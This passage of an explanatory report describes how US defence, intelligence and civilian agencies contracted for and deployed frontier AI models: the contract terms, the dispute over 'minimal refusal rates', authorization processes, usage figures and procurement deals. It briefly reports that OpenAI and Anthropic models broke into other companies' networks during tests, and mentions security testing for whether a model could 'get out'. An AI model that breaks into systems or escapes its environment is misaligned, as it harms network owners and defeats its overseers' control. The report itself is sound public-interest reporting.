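In return, the companies give feedback on the Pentagon's AI strategy, report on how their models perform, present case studies and predict how the technology will develop. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead several seminars on "responsible AI". The companies' briefings may take place in classified settings.

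Under this arrangement, the four companies advise the Pentagon on its strategy for buying the kind of product they sell, and they may learn what it intends to buy before other suppliers do. The released papers do not show whether the Pentagon has shared any particular plan, but the exchange could give the companies an advantage in later competitions. They could also benefit because the law allows production contracts without rival bids.

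The companies also agreed to send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated situation and decide how to respond. The Pentagon hoped this regular contact would help refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

The contracts also call for exercises in "risk forecasting, and threat ideation", in which the companies predict what could go wrong with models they expect to release soon. According to the contracts, frontier AI companies have advanced methods for such forecasts and a clear view of the next wave of technology, so they can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". When DefenseScoop asked in 2025 how the Pentagon had vetted the four models before making the awards, an official replied that it would assess their risks during prototyping.

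### Engineers posted to military commands

Under a clause added to its contract on 27 February 2026, OpenAI would place engineers with the military to help government employees install and use its system. The engineers could work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, which direct US forces in a particular region or type of operation. One of these, Central Command, ran the war with Iran that began the day after the contract was amended.

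The clause permits such postings but does not show where OpenAI has sent people, how many it has sent, or how close the engineers would come to decisions about operations. Helping a headquarters set up software is different from helping it choose targets, but an engineer who adapts a tool for intelligence staff may influence which targets they see.

OpenAI has presented the postings as a safeguard. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company said that engineers with security clearances would help the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". Engineers on site could notice a model failing, or staff using it for something it does badly, which the company might never learn from a distance. But they would be there to make the system useful to the command, and the amendment's "System Oversight" section, which might explain their powers of oversight,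 is entirely blacked out.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The most contested passage in the papers concerns how often OpenAI's models may refuse a request. Developers train commercial models to refuse some requests they consider dangerous. For instance, the consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes.

Document P00003 lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines them as models "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 in a separate document that it and the government signed on 6 February 2026, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

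The government then changed its account of the document. The Intercept had requested only final, signed contracts, and nothing it received was labeled a draft. When it asked whether P00003 was final, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the news outlet to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

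Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to the under secretary for research and engineering, also suggested the document might be a draft. He promised The Intercept a full explanation of how officials came to release it, then stopped replying.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the company had never agreed to such language. He said that the Pentagon proposed it in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase was not in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Bliss's statement is narrower than Evans's, since it would also be true if an earlier version of a contract had contained the phrase and had since been replaced.

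The two sides therefore agree that the Pentagon asked for the wording, and the dispute is over whether OpenAI signed it. The lawyer's first answer is evidence that it did. The paper from 6 February is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it shows that OpenAI accepted some version of P00003 without showing which text. The signed modification would probably settle the question, but neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon had produced it when The Intercept published. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over its use of copyrighted articles, which its report discloses.)

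It is also unclear how much the phrase would have changed, because the document does not set a target rate or describe the requests that the model should accept. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks it probably means "little or no safeguards on the model". It could also mean something milder. An analyst who studies enemy explosives or plans a lawful strike needs answers that a public chatbot withholds, so any useful military version would refuse less often, but it could still have other safeguards, such as monitoring or limits in the contract.

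The Pentagon appears to have sought looser safeguards from at least two suppliers, whatever OpenAI signed in February. Google's April 2026 agreement requires it to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, with no right to veto that request, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*.

### Arguments about the cooperation

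Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and military conflict at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the papers appear to be the first to detail the extent to which the companies and the Pentagon work together. She finds it notable that engineers are "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She also thinks the papers cast doubt on the companies' promises. OpenAI and Anthropic spoke in 2026 of firm limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, long after signing contracts that mention autonomous systems.

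The cooperation is closer than the companies' announcements suggested, but the contracts name autonomous systems only as one area in which the models might be refined. That term can cover unarmed drones and cyber defence software as well as weapons, so the wording alone does not show that a company broke its promise.

Khlaaf objects mainly to the risk forecasts. A company that assesses the dangers of its own product has a conflict of interest, and Khlaaf argues that letting it do so in matters of life and death subverts democratic processes. In her view, the labs' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race, over the ordinary failures of their products. She also questioned the labs' competence, because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests. She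 wants independent assessors to evaluate the risks instead.

There is still a reasonable case for involving the companies. They know the most about how their models fail, and they see new models months before anyone else does. An independent assessor would have to get much of the same information from them. Briefings on military work could also help the companies find errors that their usual tests miss. If the Pentagon is going to use commercial models, limiting their developers' involvement would probably make that use more dangerous.

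This is a good argument for collecting the companies' forecasts, but not for relying on them alone. Similarly, Shanahan said in 2025 that confidence in a model should come both from the companies sharing their internal tests and from the government's ability to run its own. Khlaaf noted at the time that the Pentagon had just halved its office for operational testing, which made it harder for the government to run those tests.

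### What remains redacted

As the projects grew, the government added deliverables but withheld their descriptions, citing military secrecy and commercial confidentiality. The February amendment to OpenAI's agreement still has the heading about testing and refining "Mission Models", but the text beneath it is blacked out, so readers cannot check whether any language about refusals remains. Toh and Ayoub write in a Brennan Center study that even basic information about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting, and whether they are safe and effective, is hard to obtain.

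The Google and xAI papers have no oversight section like the one in OpenAI's amendment, though that may only reflect which papers the government has released. In September 2026, The Intercept had only OpenAI's document on classified networks and was still waiting for the other companies' documents.

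## How does a commercial model get onto military networks?

Before military staff can use a commercial model, the Pentagon must approve the cloud that hosts it, test the system for security weaknesses and formally accept the remaining risks. In early 2026 this approval routinely took three to six months or longer. That January, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, but ChatGPT took almost seven months to reach GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main AI platform for office work. By September at least 1.7 million people had used the platform, and the Pentagon had moved most of its classified AI work from Anthropic's Claude to rival models.

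### Cloud hosting and Impact Levels

Frontier models run in large data centres, many owned by cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) decides which commercial clouds may hold military data. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) defines four Impact Levels, based on how sensitive the data is and how much harm a leak, a corrupted file or an outage could cause.

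| Level | Data | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Unclassified information with no special controls | Users connect through the cloud company's ordinary internet link |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | Traffic passes through a military access point, and administrators must be US persons |
| IL5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | As for IL4, with further security controls |
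| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Only clouds reserved for the Pentagon or the federal government, either standalone or connected to Secret networks |

Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel files, is not secret, but the government may not release it freely. Much of the Pentagon's office work involves it, so a chatbot limited to IL2 would be of little use there.

Officials also refer to Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. DISA's guide has no such level and leaves work above Secret to other policies, so the public rules do not show the requirements a model must meet.

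The guide also calls for the military to encrypt its stored data with keys that the cloud company does not control. If the Pentagon leaves a supplier, it can then make the data unreadable by destroying the keys, without the supplier's help.

### Security testing and authorization to operate

The Pentagon approves the cloud and the system that runs on it separately. DISA grants a cloud service a provisional authorization, confirming that it meets the rules for hosting data at a particular level. Google Cloud holds one for IL5, according to its *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*. A military office that wants to run a chatbot on that cloud still needs an authorization to operate. The official who grants it reviews the security evidence and takes responsibility for the remaining risk.

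OpenAI and the Pentagon, for example, had to build ChatGPT Mil, the military version of ChatGPT, in an environment separate from the commercial product, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). A former defense official who had worked on similar tests called the process "arduous". The team has to find enough computing power, keep track of users and what each may see, compile the data the model will draw on and anticipate what people will ask. While the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) builds the environment, the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

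The armed services also repeat much of one another's work. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, Courtney (2026) writes that an authorization to operate usually takes three to six months or more in the Army, Navy and Air Force. An Army approval for the office network does not cover devices in the field, which need their own assessment. The services repeat performance testing too. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts engine failures and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers would start again and would not even have to read the Air Force's results.

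### How the model reaches the user

Staff reach an approved model in one of three ways. For unclassified work, they can open GenAI.mil in a browser and choose a chatbot. On a classified network, the Pentagon can install a model for staff with the right clearance. An integrator such as Palantir can also build the model into software that a unit already uses.

An integrator can save a model developer a lot of work. A system running on an approved cloud inherits many of the cloud's security controls, and the integrator already has customers, data connections and cleared staff. Claude first reached users on classified networks this way.

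### The January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a six-page order to speed all this up, the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). He wanted an "AI-first" force and ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects" to lead the way:

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
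| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Better simulations using AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Faster development of weapons from technical intelligence, "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | More active methods of deterrence |
| GenAI.mil | Office work | Leading models for three million staff, at all classification levels |
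| Enterprise Agents | Office work | A standard way to build and deploy AI agents |

Each project has one leader, who reports progress every month and had six months to give a first demonstration. Hegseth also told the CDAO to measure staff use of AI systems and what difference the systems made, and said future funding would depend largely on those figures. This gives offices a reason to report high usage, which could affect the Pentagon's figures for GenAI.mil.

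Hegseth created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He named authorizations to operate, testing, contracting and data sharing among the areas where rules were slowing things down. He wrote that the Pentagon should approach these trade-offs "as if we were at war" and treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

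The board cannot waive rules made by Congress, which had passed several weeks before. The annual defence policy act, signed on 18 December 2025, gave the Pentagon 180 days to write an AI cybersecurity policy covering threats such as data leaks and tampering with models. It also required a team to develop standards for testing and assessing models. Courtney adds that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they arise. He thinks the Pentagon needs a standing process for one service to accept another's approval by default.

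The orders on data were more forceful, giving every part of the Pentagon 30 days to provide the CDAO with an up-to-date catalogue of its data. The CDAO may order the release of any Pentagon data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security rules. An office that refuses a request must justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering within seven days. This access matters for commercial models because they initially contain little information from the military's own records.

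In the same memorandum, Hegseth ordered that new AI contracts permit "any lawful use" and told the CDAO to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release. This target was to be a "primary procurement criterion", so a company that missed it could lose future business, even though much of the delay comes from government approvals.

### Did the Pentagon meet the 30-day target?

The two chatbots added to GenAI.mil in 2026 took far longer than 30 days. On 9 February, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that ChatGPT would join the platform. In mid-June it expected to launch in "early July", according to Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026). ChatGPT Mil went live on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement and about eight weeks after the expected date.

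Grok was delayed longer. In mid-January, Hegseth said it would go live "later this month" (Lopez, 2026, *‘SWAT Team’ Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*), but it arrived seven months late, on the same day as ChatGPT. Both products had cleared IL5, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

The target is counted from a model's public release, so these delays are only an approximate test of it. The Department of War's announcement of ChatGPT Mil does not name a model version, so outsiders cannot tell how old the underlying model was. Setting up a new supplier also takes longer than updating a model in an existing environment. A fairer test would be how quickly staff received new versions of Google's Gemini, which had been on the platform from the start.

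Still, any model that OpenAI released between the memorandum and the end of July missed the target on GenAI.mil, because the platform had no OpenAI model. The delay of almost seven months is close to Courtney's estimate for an ordinary authorization. The memorandum does not seem to have made the process much faster, at least for new suppliers.

### How many people use GenAI.mil?

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with Gemini as its only model. Hegseth announced it to staff by email, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and Space Force adopted GenAI.mil as their preferred AI system. A Navy spokesperson told Vincent that it was the "mandated platform" for the department's users, so some of its growth reflects instructions from above as well as demand.

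The number of people who had ever used GenAI.mil passed one million within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and had reached 1.7 million by early July, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, gave the same total on 22 September, out of about three million staff. He estimated that half a million of them were "power users" who used generative AI "pretty much every day", according to Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*.

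A much higher figure of 1.5 million daily users almost certainly counts everyone who had tried the Pentagon's AI platform. It comes from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who said in June that this many people were "using AI every day", as DefenseScoop reported. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) then described them as daily users. By May the platform had handled about 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, according to CDO Magazine (2026). That is about 44 prompts per person in roughly five months, or two a week.

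The starting figure of 80,000 in Constantin's headline is misleading too. Mazol used it for the number of people using the military's earlier, in-house AI tools when Trump's second term began, while Michael dated it to December 2025. Either way, it describes AI use before GenAI.mil, which started with no users.

The latest figure is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Within about a day of Mazol's remarks, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly count higher than Mazol's all-time total for the platform. Mazol may have been using an old number, since the total had supposedly not changed since early July, and the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok could have brought in several hundred thousand new people after that. The weekly figure could also count something other than individuals, such as separate accounts for each chatbot. Mazol's figure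 of half a million, or about one in six staff, is the most useful guide to regular use, though it is also an estimate.

### What staff do with it, and what they complain about

Most of the known uses are ordinary office work. Staff have used the platform for tasks ranging from job descriptions to reports for Congress, according to Constantin. By May they had uploaded 6.9 million documents. The CDAO has been moving its search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents onto the platform. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that ChatGPT Mil could help with repetitive jobs such as filling in travel forms, and an OpenAI official suggested to Nextgov that logistics staff could use it to reconcile supply and maintenance updates. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon said they did not want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat.

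One defense official who spoke to Nextgov preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text, which is a reason to offer several models. Another official, interviewed for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), would not look at a team member's work until that person had run it through AI at least once. The official admitted that AI was "not perfect" but wanted to force staff to learn to use it.

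Staff complained early on about a lack of guidance. A week after the launch, the Pentagon was telling people to use the tools in their daily work but had not released comprehensive guides or formal training, sources told DefenseScoop. By July 2026 the CDAO was sending trainers to bases, including Pearl Harbor, where they taught sailors to build AI agents.

A later complaint was that the platform did much less than commercial products. One official told Vincent in September that a paid Claude subscription at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official said GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox and had no API, a connection that lets other software use a model. The official also could not build agents on it. The Pentagon had said that staff created 100,000 agents by April, so the official probably meant agents that can act in other programs,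 which would need such connections.

The Pentagon claimed that the platform cut "many tasks from months to days" but gave no examples or measurements. The official's comparison suggests that at least some staff see much smaller gains.

Computing power may limit what the Pentagon can add. Cameron Stanley, who became head of the CDAO in January 2026, said in September that the spread of AI into every product "scares me", because neither the Pentagon nor industry had enough capacity to run it all. He wanted staff to use models no larger than each task required.

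### Why one model did most of the classified work

Claude had been available on classified networks through Palantir's IL6 system since November 2024. OpenAI did not agree to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks until February 2026, and Google's classified deal followed in April. Michael told Vincent that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", which he called a mistake regardless of any dispute with the supplier. If another company's model had become better, the military would have been left with a worse one.

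Michael did not explain how this happened. The most likely reason is that the Pentagon had little choice at first and then little incentive to add a second model. Claude already worked inside a tool that units were using, and any rival would have needed months of security work to offer the same service. The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude to GenAI.mil. That plan ended when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

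### The May 2026 agreements

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to deploy AI on its classified networks, and it added Oracle a few hours later. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities* lists all eight companies, which are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX had merged with xAI earlier in the year, so its listing covers Grok. Reflection is a start-up backed by Nvidia.

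The eight companies that the announcement calls "frontier artificial intelligence companies" do different jobs. Michael divided them into developers of proprietary models, suppliers of open-source models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Open-source models were new to the Pentagon's classified work. A model developer without its own secure cloud needs an infrastructure company to host its models.

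The agreements cover IL6 and IL7 and allow "lawful operational use". When the Pentagon announced them, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or how much, if anything, it would pay. More than four months later, Mazol still described spreading frontier models across the Secret and Top Secret networks, and into the more tightly restricted special access programs, as future work.

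### Moving classified work off Claude

The Pentagon could replace Claude only where another model had permission to run, so it first needed agreements with rivals. Replacing Claude was harder because military offices and other contractors had built it deeply into their own systems. In the January memorandum, Hegseth had told managers to design AI systems so that another company could replace a part without the main contractor's help, but systems built before then might not have allowed this.

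On 10 September Michael said "about 90%" of the move was complete and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for targeting among other things, had switched "months ago". Michael did not say whether the 90% measured systems, users or the amount of work, so the remaining 10% could be a few minor tools or some of the hardest systems to change.

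Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. He had led the Pentagon's side of the argument with Anthropic and offered no test results, so his comparison is weak evidence about which model works best. His remarks do show that at least two companies' models had replaced Claude in Maven by then. The Pentagon had reduced its dependence on any one model developer, but Maven's users still reached every model through Palantir's software.

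## How did frontier AI reach intelligence and civilian agencies?

Intelligence agencies and civilian departments got frontier AI largely outside the Pentagon's four main agreements. The CIA was testing commercial models by 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic announced a version of Claude made for classified work. From August 2025, civilian agencies could order ordinary business versions of the main chatbots for a dollar or less per agency. These offers earned the companies almost nothing but made AI tools available to millions of staff, and at least one department then struggled to give them up. The energy department's laboratories got access by working with the companies on research.

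### Early use at the CIA

Intelligence analysts do much of their most sensitive work in secure rooms where they cannot use commercial chatbots, so they had to wait for models that could run on secure systems. In May 2024 Microsoft made OpenAI's GPT-4 available on its top-secret government cloud, according to Washington Technology's *The US intelligence community is embracing generative AI* (2024). A 2023 report said the CIA was building its own language model.

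The CIA's technology chief, Nand Mulchandani, told Fortune (2024) that the agency was also trying all the major commercial models without committing to any, partly because they kept overtaking one another. The CIA was more cautious than the Pentagon, which relied on Claude alone for most of its classified AI work until 2026. Mulchandani would not name the suppliers or say whether the CIA used generative AI for anything major on classified networks. He said analysts needed to know for certain where each piece of information came from, which language models were poor at showing.

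Poulson reports that Anthropic had worked with the CIA and Australia's Office of National Intelligence since at least late 2023. If so, the work began months before Anthropic announced in June 2024 that selected agencies could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. That early work may have been only testing.

By 2026 the CIA was planning much wider use of AI. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said every CIA analysis platform would have "AI co-workers" within a couple of years, according to Cointelegraph, which cites Politico. The AI would help officers draft key judgments, test conclusions and spot trends in foreign intelligence, while people would still make the main decisions.

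### Claude Gov

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models that it sells only to US national security customers working in classified environments. Anthropic said agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the models as saying they can run on top-secret systems.

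Anthropic also changed how the models respond to classified material. An ordinary model may refuse to work with it, which makes the model of little use to an analyst who reads mostly classified documents. Claude Gov models "refuse less" when given such material, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic is building new Claude AI models specifically for US national security*. Anthropic said the models had passed the same safety tests as its other models.

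The Pentagon asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates." Anthropic's earlier change was a partial precedent, but it was narrower and concerned work with classified material.

### OpenAI's agreement with Cyber Command

OpenAI's $3.5 million agreement with US Cyber Command ran for a year from 16 October 2025. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* (2025) gives its purpose only as "AI platform training", so outsiders cannot tell which staff OpenAI trained or for what tasks. Cyber Command committed the whole sum at signing, which the Pentagon did not do in its larger agreement with OpenAI. Officials classed the training as a prototype, which shows that the Pentagon can apply that term loosely.

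Poulson raises a possible conflict of interest because Paul Nakasone, an OpenAI board member, used to lead both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. OpenAI did not answer Poulson's question about what it had done to manage the conflict. Poulson offers no evidence that Nakasone influenced the award, which HigherGov lists as open to competition.

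On 2 March 2026, while the agreement was still in force, OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", would not use OpenAI's services. Training Cyber Command's staff did not break that promise as worded, because Cyber Command is a military command. But it has long shared a commander with the NSA and works closely with it, which makes the distinction less reassuring.

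### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly kept using Anthropic's Mythos model after the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Mythos is good at finding security flaws in software, which helps both to protect networks and to break into them. News organisations reported the NSA's use of the model in April 2026, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

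That access proved unreliable. In June, parts of the agency lost the use of a newer version after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). By August, the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency was also taking a key role in a new government programme in which companies voluntarily submit models for testing. These tests could show the NSA what a model can do even if the agency has no contract to use it.

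### Chatbots for a dollar

Civilian agencies buy much of their software through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing office. GSA negotiates terms with suppliers and lists their products on its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue that any agency can order from without starting a new negotiation. In August 2025, GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the schedule.

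Within weeks GSA had also announced special offers from all three developers under "OneGov", its programme for buying as one large customer. OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to each agency for $1 for a year (GSA, 2025). Anthropic matched the price and also opened its offer to Congress and the courts (GSA, 2025). Google charged 47 cents per agency (GSA, 2025). The government had previously paid $191 a year for each ChatGPT user, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that rate, an agency with 10,000 users would have paid about $1.9 million a year.

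By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. Far fewer may use them, as OpenAI counted just over a million users across federal, state and local government.

GSA estimates that the AI offers saved about $1.4 billion and reached 3.5 million federal employees. That is about $400 a person, more than twice the old price of ChatGPT. Some staff could use several products, which may explain part of the difference, but GSA probably also counted discounts on software that agencies would never have bought at full price.

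### What the companies gain

The companies accepted these prices to gain a foothold in government. Shadid's *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* compares the strategy to that of Palantir and SpaceX, which used cheap early projects to win much larger federal contracts. A supplier already working with an agency has passed its security reviews and knows its staff, who also know the product.

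Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local government organisations were using Claude by October 2026, and that use in federal civilian agencies had grown about twentyfold in a year. It does not give the number of users, so the growth may have started from a very low base.

### What happens when the price rises

Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the main drawbacks of a dollar deal appear later. Staff build their habits and projects around one chatbot, so the agency has to disrupt their work if it wants to leave. The government's own purchasing rules include a warning about suppliers that bid below cost to win business. In a paper quoted by FedScoop, Tillipman wrote that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal." Taking the tools away is also risky, because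 staff may turn to ones their agency has not approved. In a Thomson Reuters study, 27% of government professionals said they already used such tools.

By contrast, Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, says that agencies lose bargaining power when they buy separately, because each negotiates alone and may get different terms.

The Department of Health and Human Services gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. On 19 October 2026, with the dollar offer about to end, it announced that it would pay Anthropic to continue the service without inviting rival bids. The department said that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis. In FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026), Tillipman said that the notice looked like an admission of dependence because it described fairly general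 chatbot services.

Her criticism is persuasive. The department had known for months that the cheap offer would end. A switch was also possible, since the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of the department, had begun moving its own chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini earlier that year. However, moving an entire workforce is harder than replacing the model inside one tool, and the department described the award as a stopgap before an open competition.

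For other agencies the new terms were milder than a return to full price. By 25 November, GSA's *Buy SI* listed these offers:

| Company | Price | Valid until |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% discount on use | December 2028 |
| Anthropic | 40% discount on use | January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

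OpenAI and Anthropic now charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Neither requires a minimum purchase, and OpenAI dropped its usual monthly licence fee of $15 per user, according to MeriTalk. An agency whose staff rarely use the tools could pay less than it would under a per-user licence.

The risk falls on agencies that use AI heavily. Extra use cost them nothing under the dollar deals, but now every request adds to the bill. The research firm Gartner says such costs are hard to predict because suppliers do not make clear how they count and bill tokens, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, warns that a few heavy users can account for much of the spending. A percentage discount also offers limited protection if the supplier can raise the base price.

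GSA's own platform, USAi, which lets agencies try models from several companies, is also no longer free. Agencies now pay a platform fee plus usage costs, according to Will (2026), *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*.

### How small civilian spending is

Few agencies had AI contracts. In the Brookings count of contracts that mention AI, Denford and colleagues found them at 17 agencies in the 2022 batch, 23 in the 2024 batch and 28 in the 2026 batch, out of 441 agencies. The Executive Office of the President, the National Transportation Safety Board and the US Agency for International Development each had a single contract worth less than $300,000.

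Agencies outside the Pentagon together had contracts worth up to about $1.1 billion in the latest batch, just over 1% of the federal total. The health department had 134 contracts and NASA had 71.

These figures are a poor measure of how many civil servants use AI. A one-dollar order adds almost nothing to a spending total, and the Brookings search may miss an order that names "ChatGPT" without mentioning AI. Future counts will probably show more civilian spending as agencies start paying for use, even if staff use the tools no more than before.

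### The ban on Anthropic

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and its purchasing catalogue the same day. A federal court in California paused the order on 26 March, and GSA then restored the company's products.

The ban therefore interrupted civilian purchases for about a month, but its effects lasted longer where agencies had already begun to switch, as with Elsa. GSA had already put Claude back on sale when Denford and colleagues wrote in May that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk had effectively ended the company's work with the rest of the government. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and again in July. In August the same court barred the administration from enforcing the measures that cut Anthropic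 off from the government, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

Officials continued to contradict one another. On 2 September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together". The next day the Pentagon's Emil Michael posted that the company was still designated a supply-chain risk. Simona Grossi, a law professor who supported Anthropic in court, told FedScoop that these mixed messages could put off other customers who feared becoming the administration's next target.

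### The national laboratories and the Genesis Mission

The energy department runs laboratories that study physics, energy and materials, some of which also design and maintain nuclear weapons. The department first bought Claude in 2024. In July 2025 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the weapons laboratories, decided to offer Claude to more than 10,000 staff. Anthropic said this would support research on nuclear deterrence, energy security and materials. In 2026 the department's top technology official told FedScoop that "everybody wants" Claude. OpenAI has worked with another weapons laboratory, Los Alamos.

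The Genesis Mission made this kind of cooperation national policy. Trump started it with an executive order on 24 November 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. It requires the energy department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single platform, where researchers can train specialised models and use AI agents to test ideas. In December the department announced collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

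These agreements are statements of intent to work together, not software orders, so they can bring frontier models into government without appearing in contract counts. They could give the companies contact with leading scientists and hard problems they can use to improve their models. The laboratories gain early access to the models, but must keep weapons research separate from the science they share.

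### Sensitive data and surveillance

Civilian agencies hold medical files, tax returns and immigration records. Most of these are unclassified, but a leak could harm millions of people. GSA requires cloud suppliers to have or be seeking approval under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. GSA also advises agencies to check what data they may share with a model, how the supplier protects it and where it is stored. These checks reduce the risk of a leak but do not determine what an agency may do with its own data. The GSA offers are open to every federal agency, including law enforcement. A model that summarises case files can also assemble a profile of someone from scattered records.

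The main concern with intelligence agencies is that tools for foreign intelligence could process Americans' data. *US Intelligence Agencies Secure Contract with Anthropic AI Amid Controversy*, an article from the investment news site Value the Markets, reports that the administration has resumed a classified contract that lets the NSA and other agencies use Mythos but keeps the model away from data on US citizens. If that is accurate, the limit would be hard to apply, because communications intercepted abroad often include Americans, and someone would have to filter out their data before the model processed it.

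Chat histories are themselves sensitive. Poulson notes that PenLink, which makes wiretapping technology, trains investigators to obtain suspects' Google searches, and expects police and intelligence agencies to seek chatbot records in the same way. Government users also leave such records, and a foreign spy who obtained an analyst's questions could learn what the agency was investigating.

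## How have frontier models been used in military operations, and how reliable are they?

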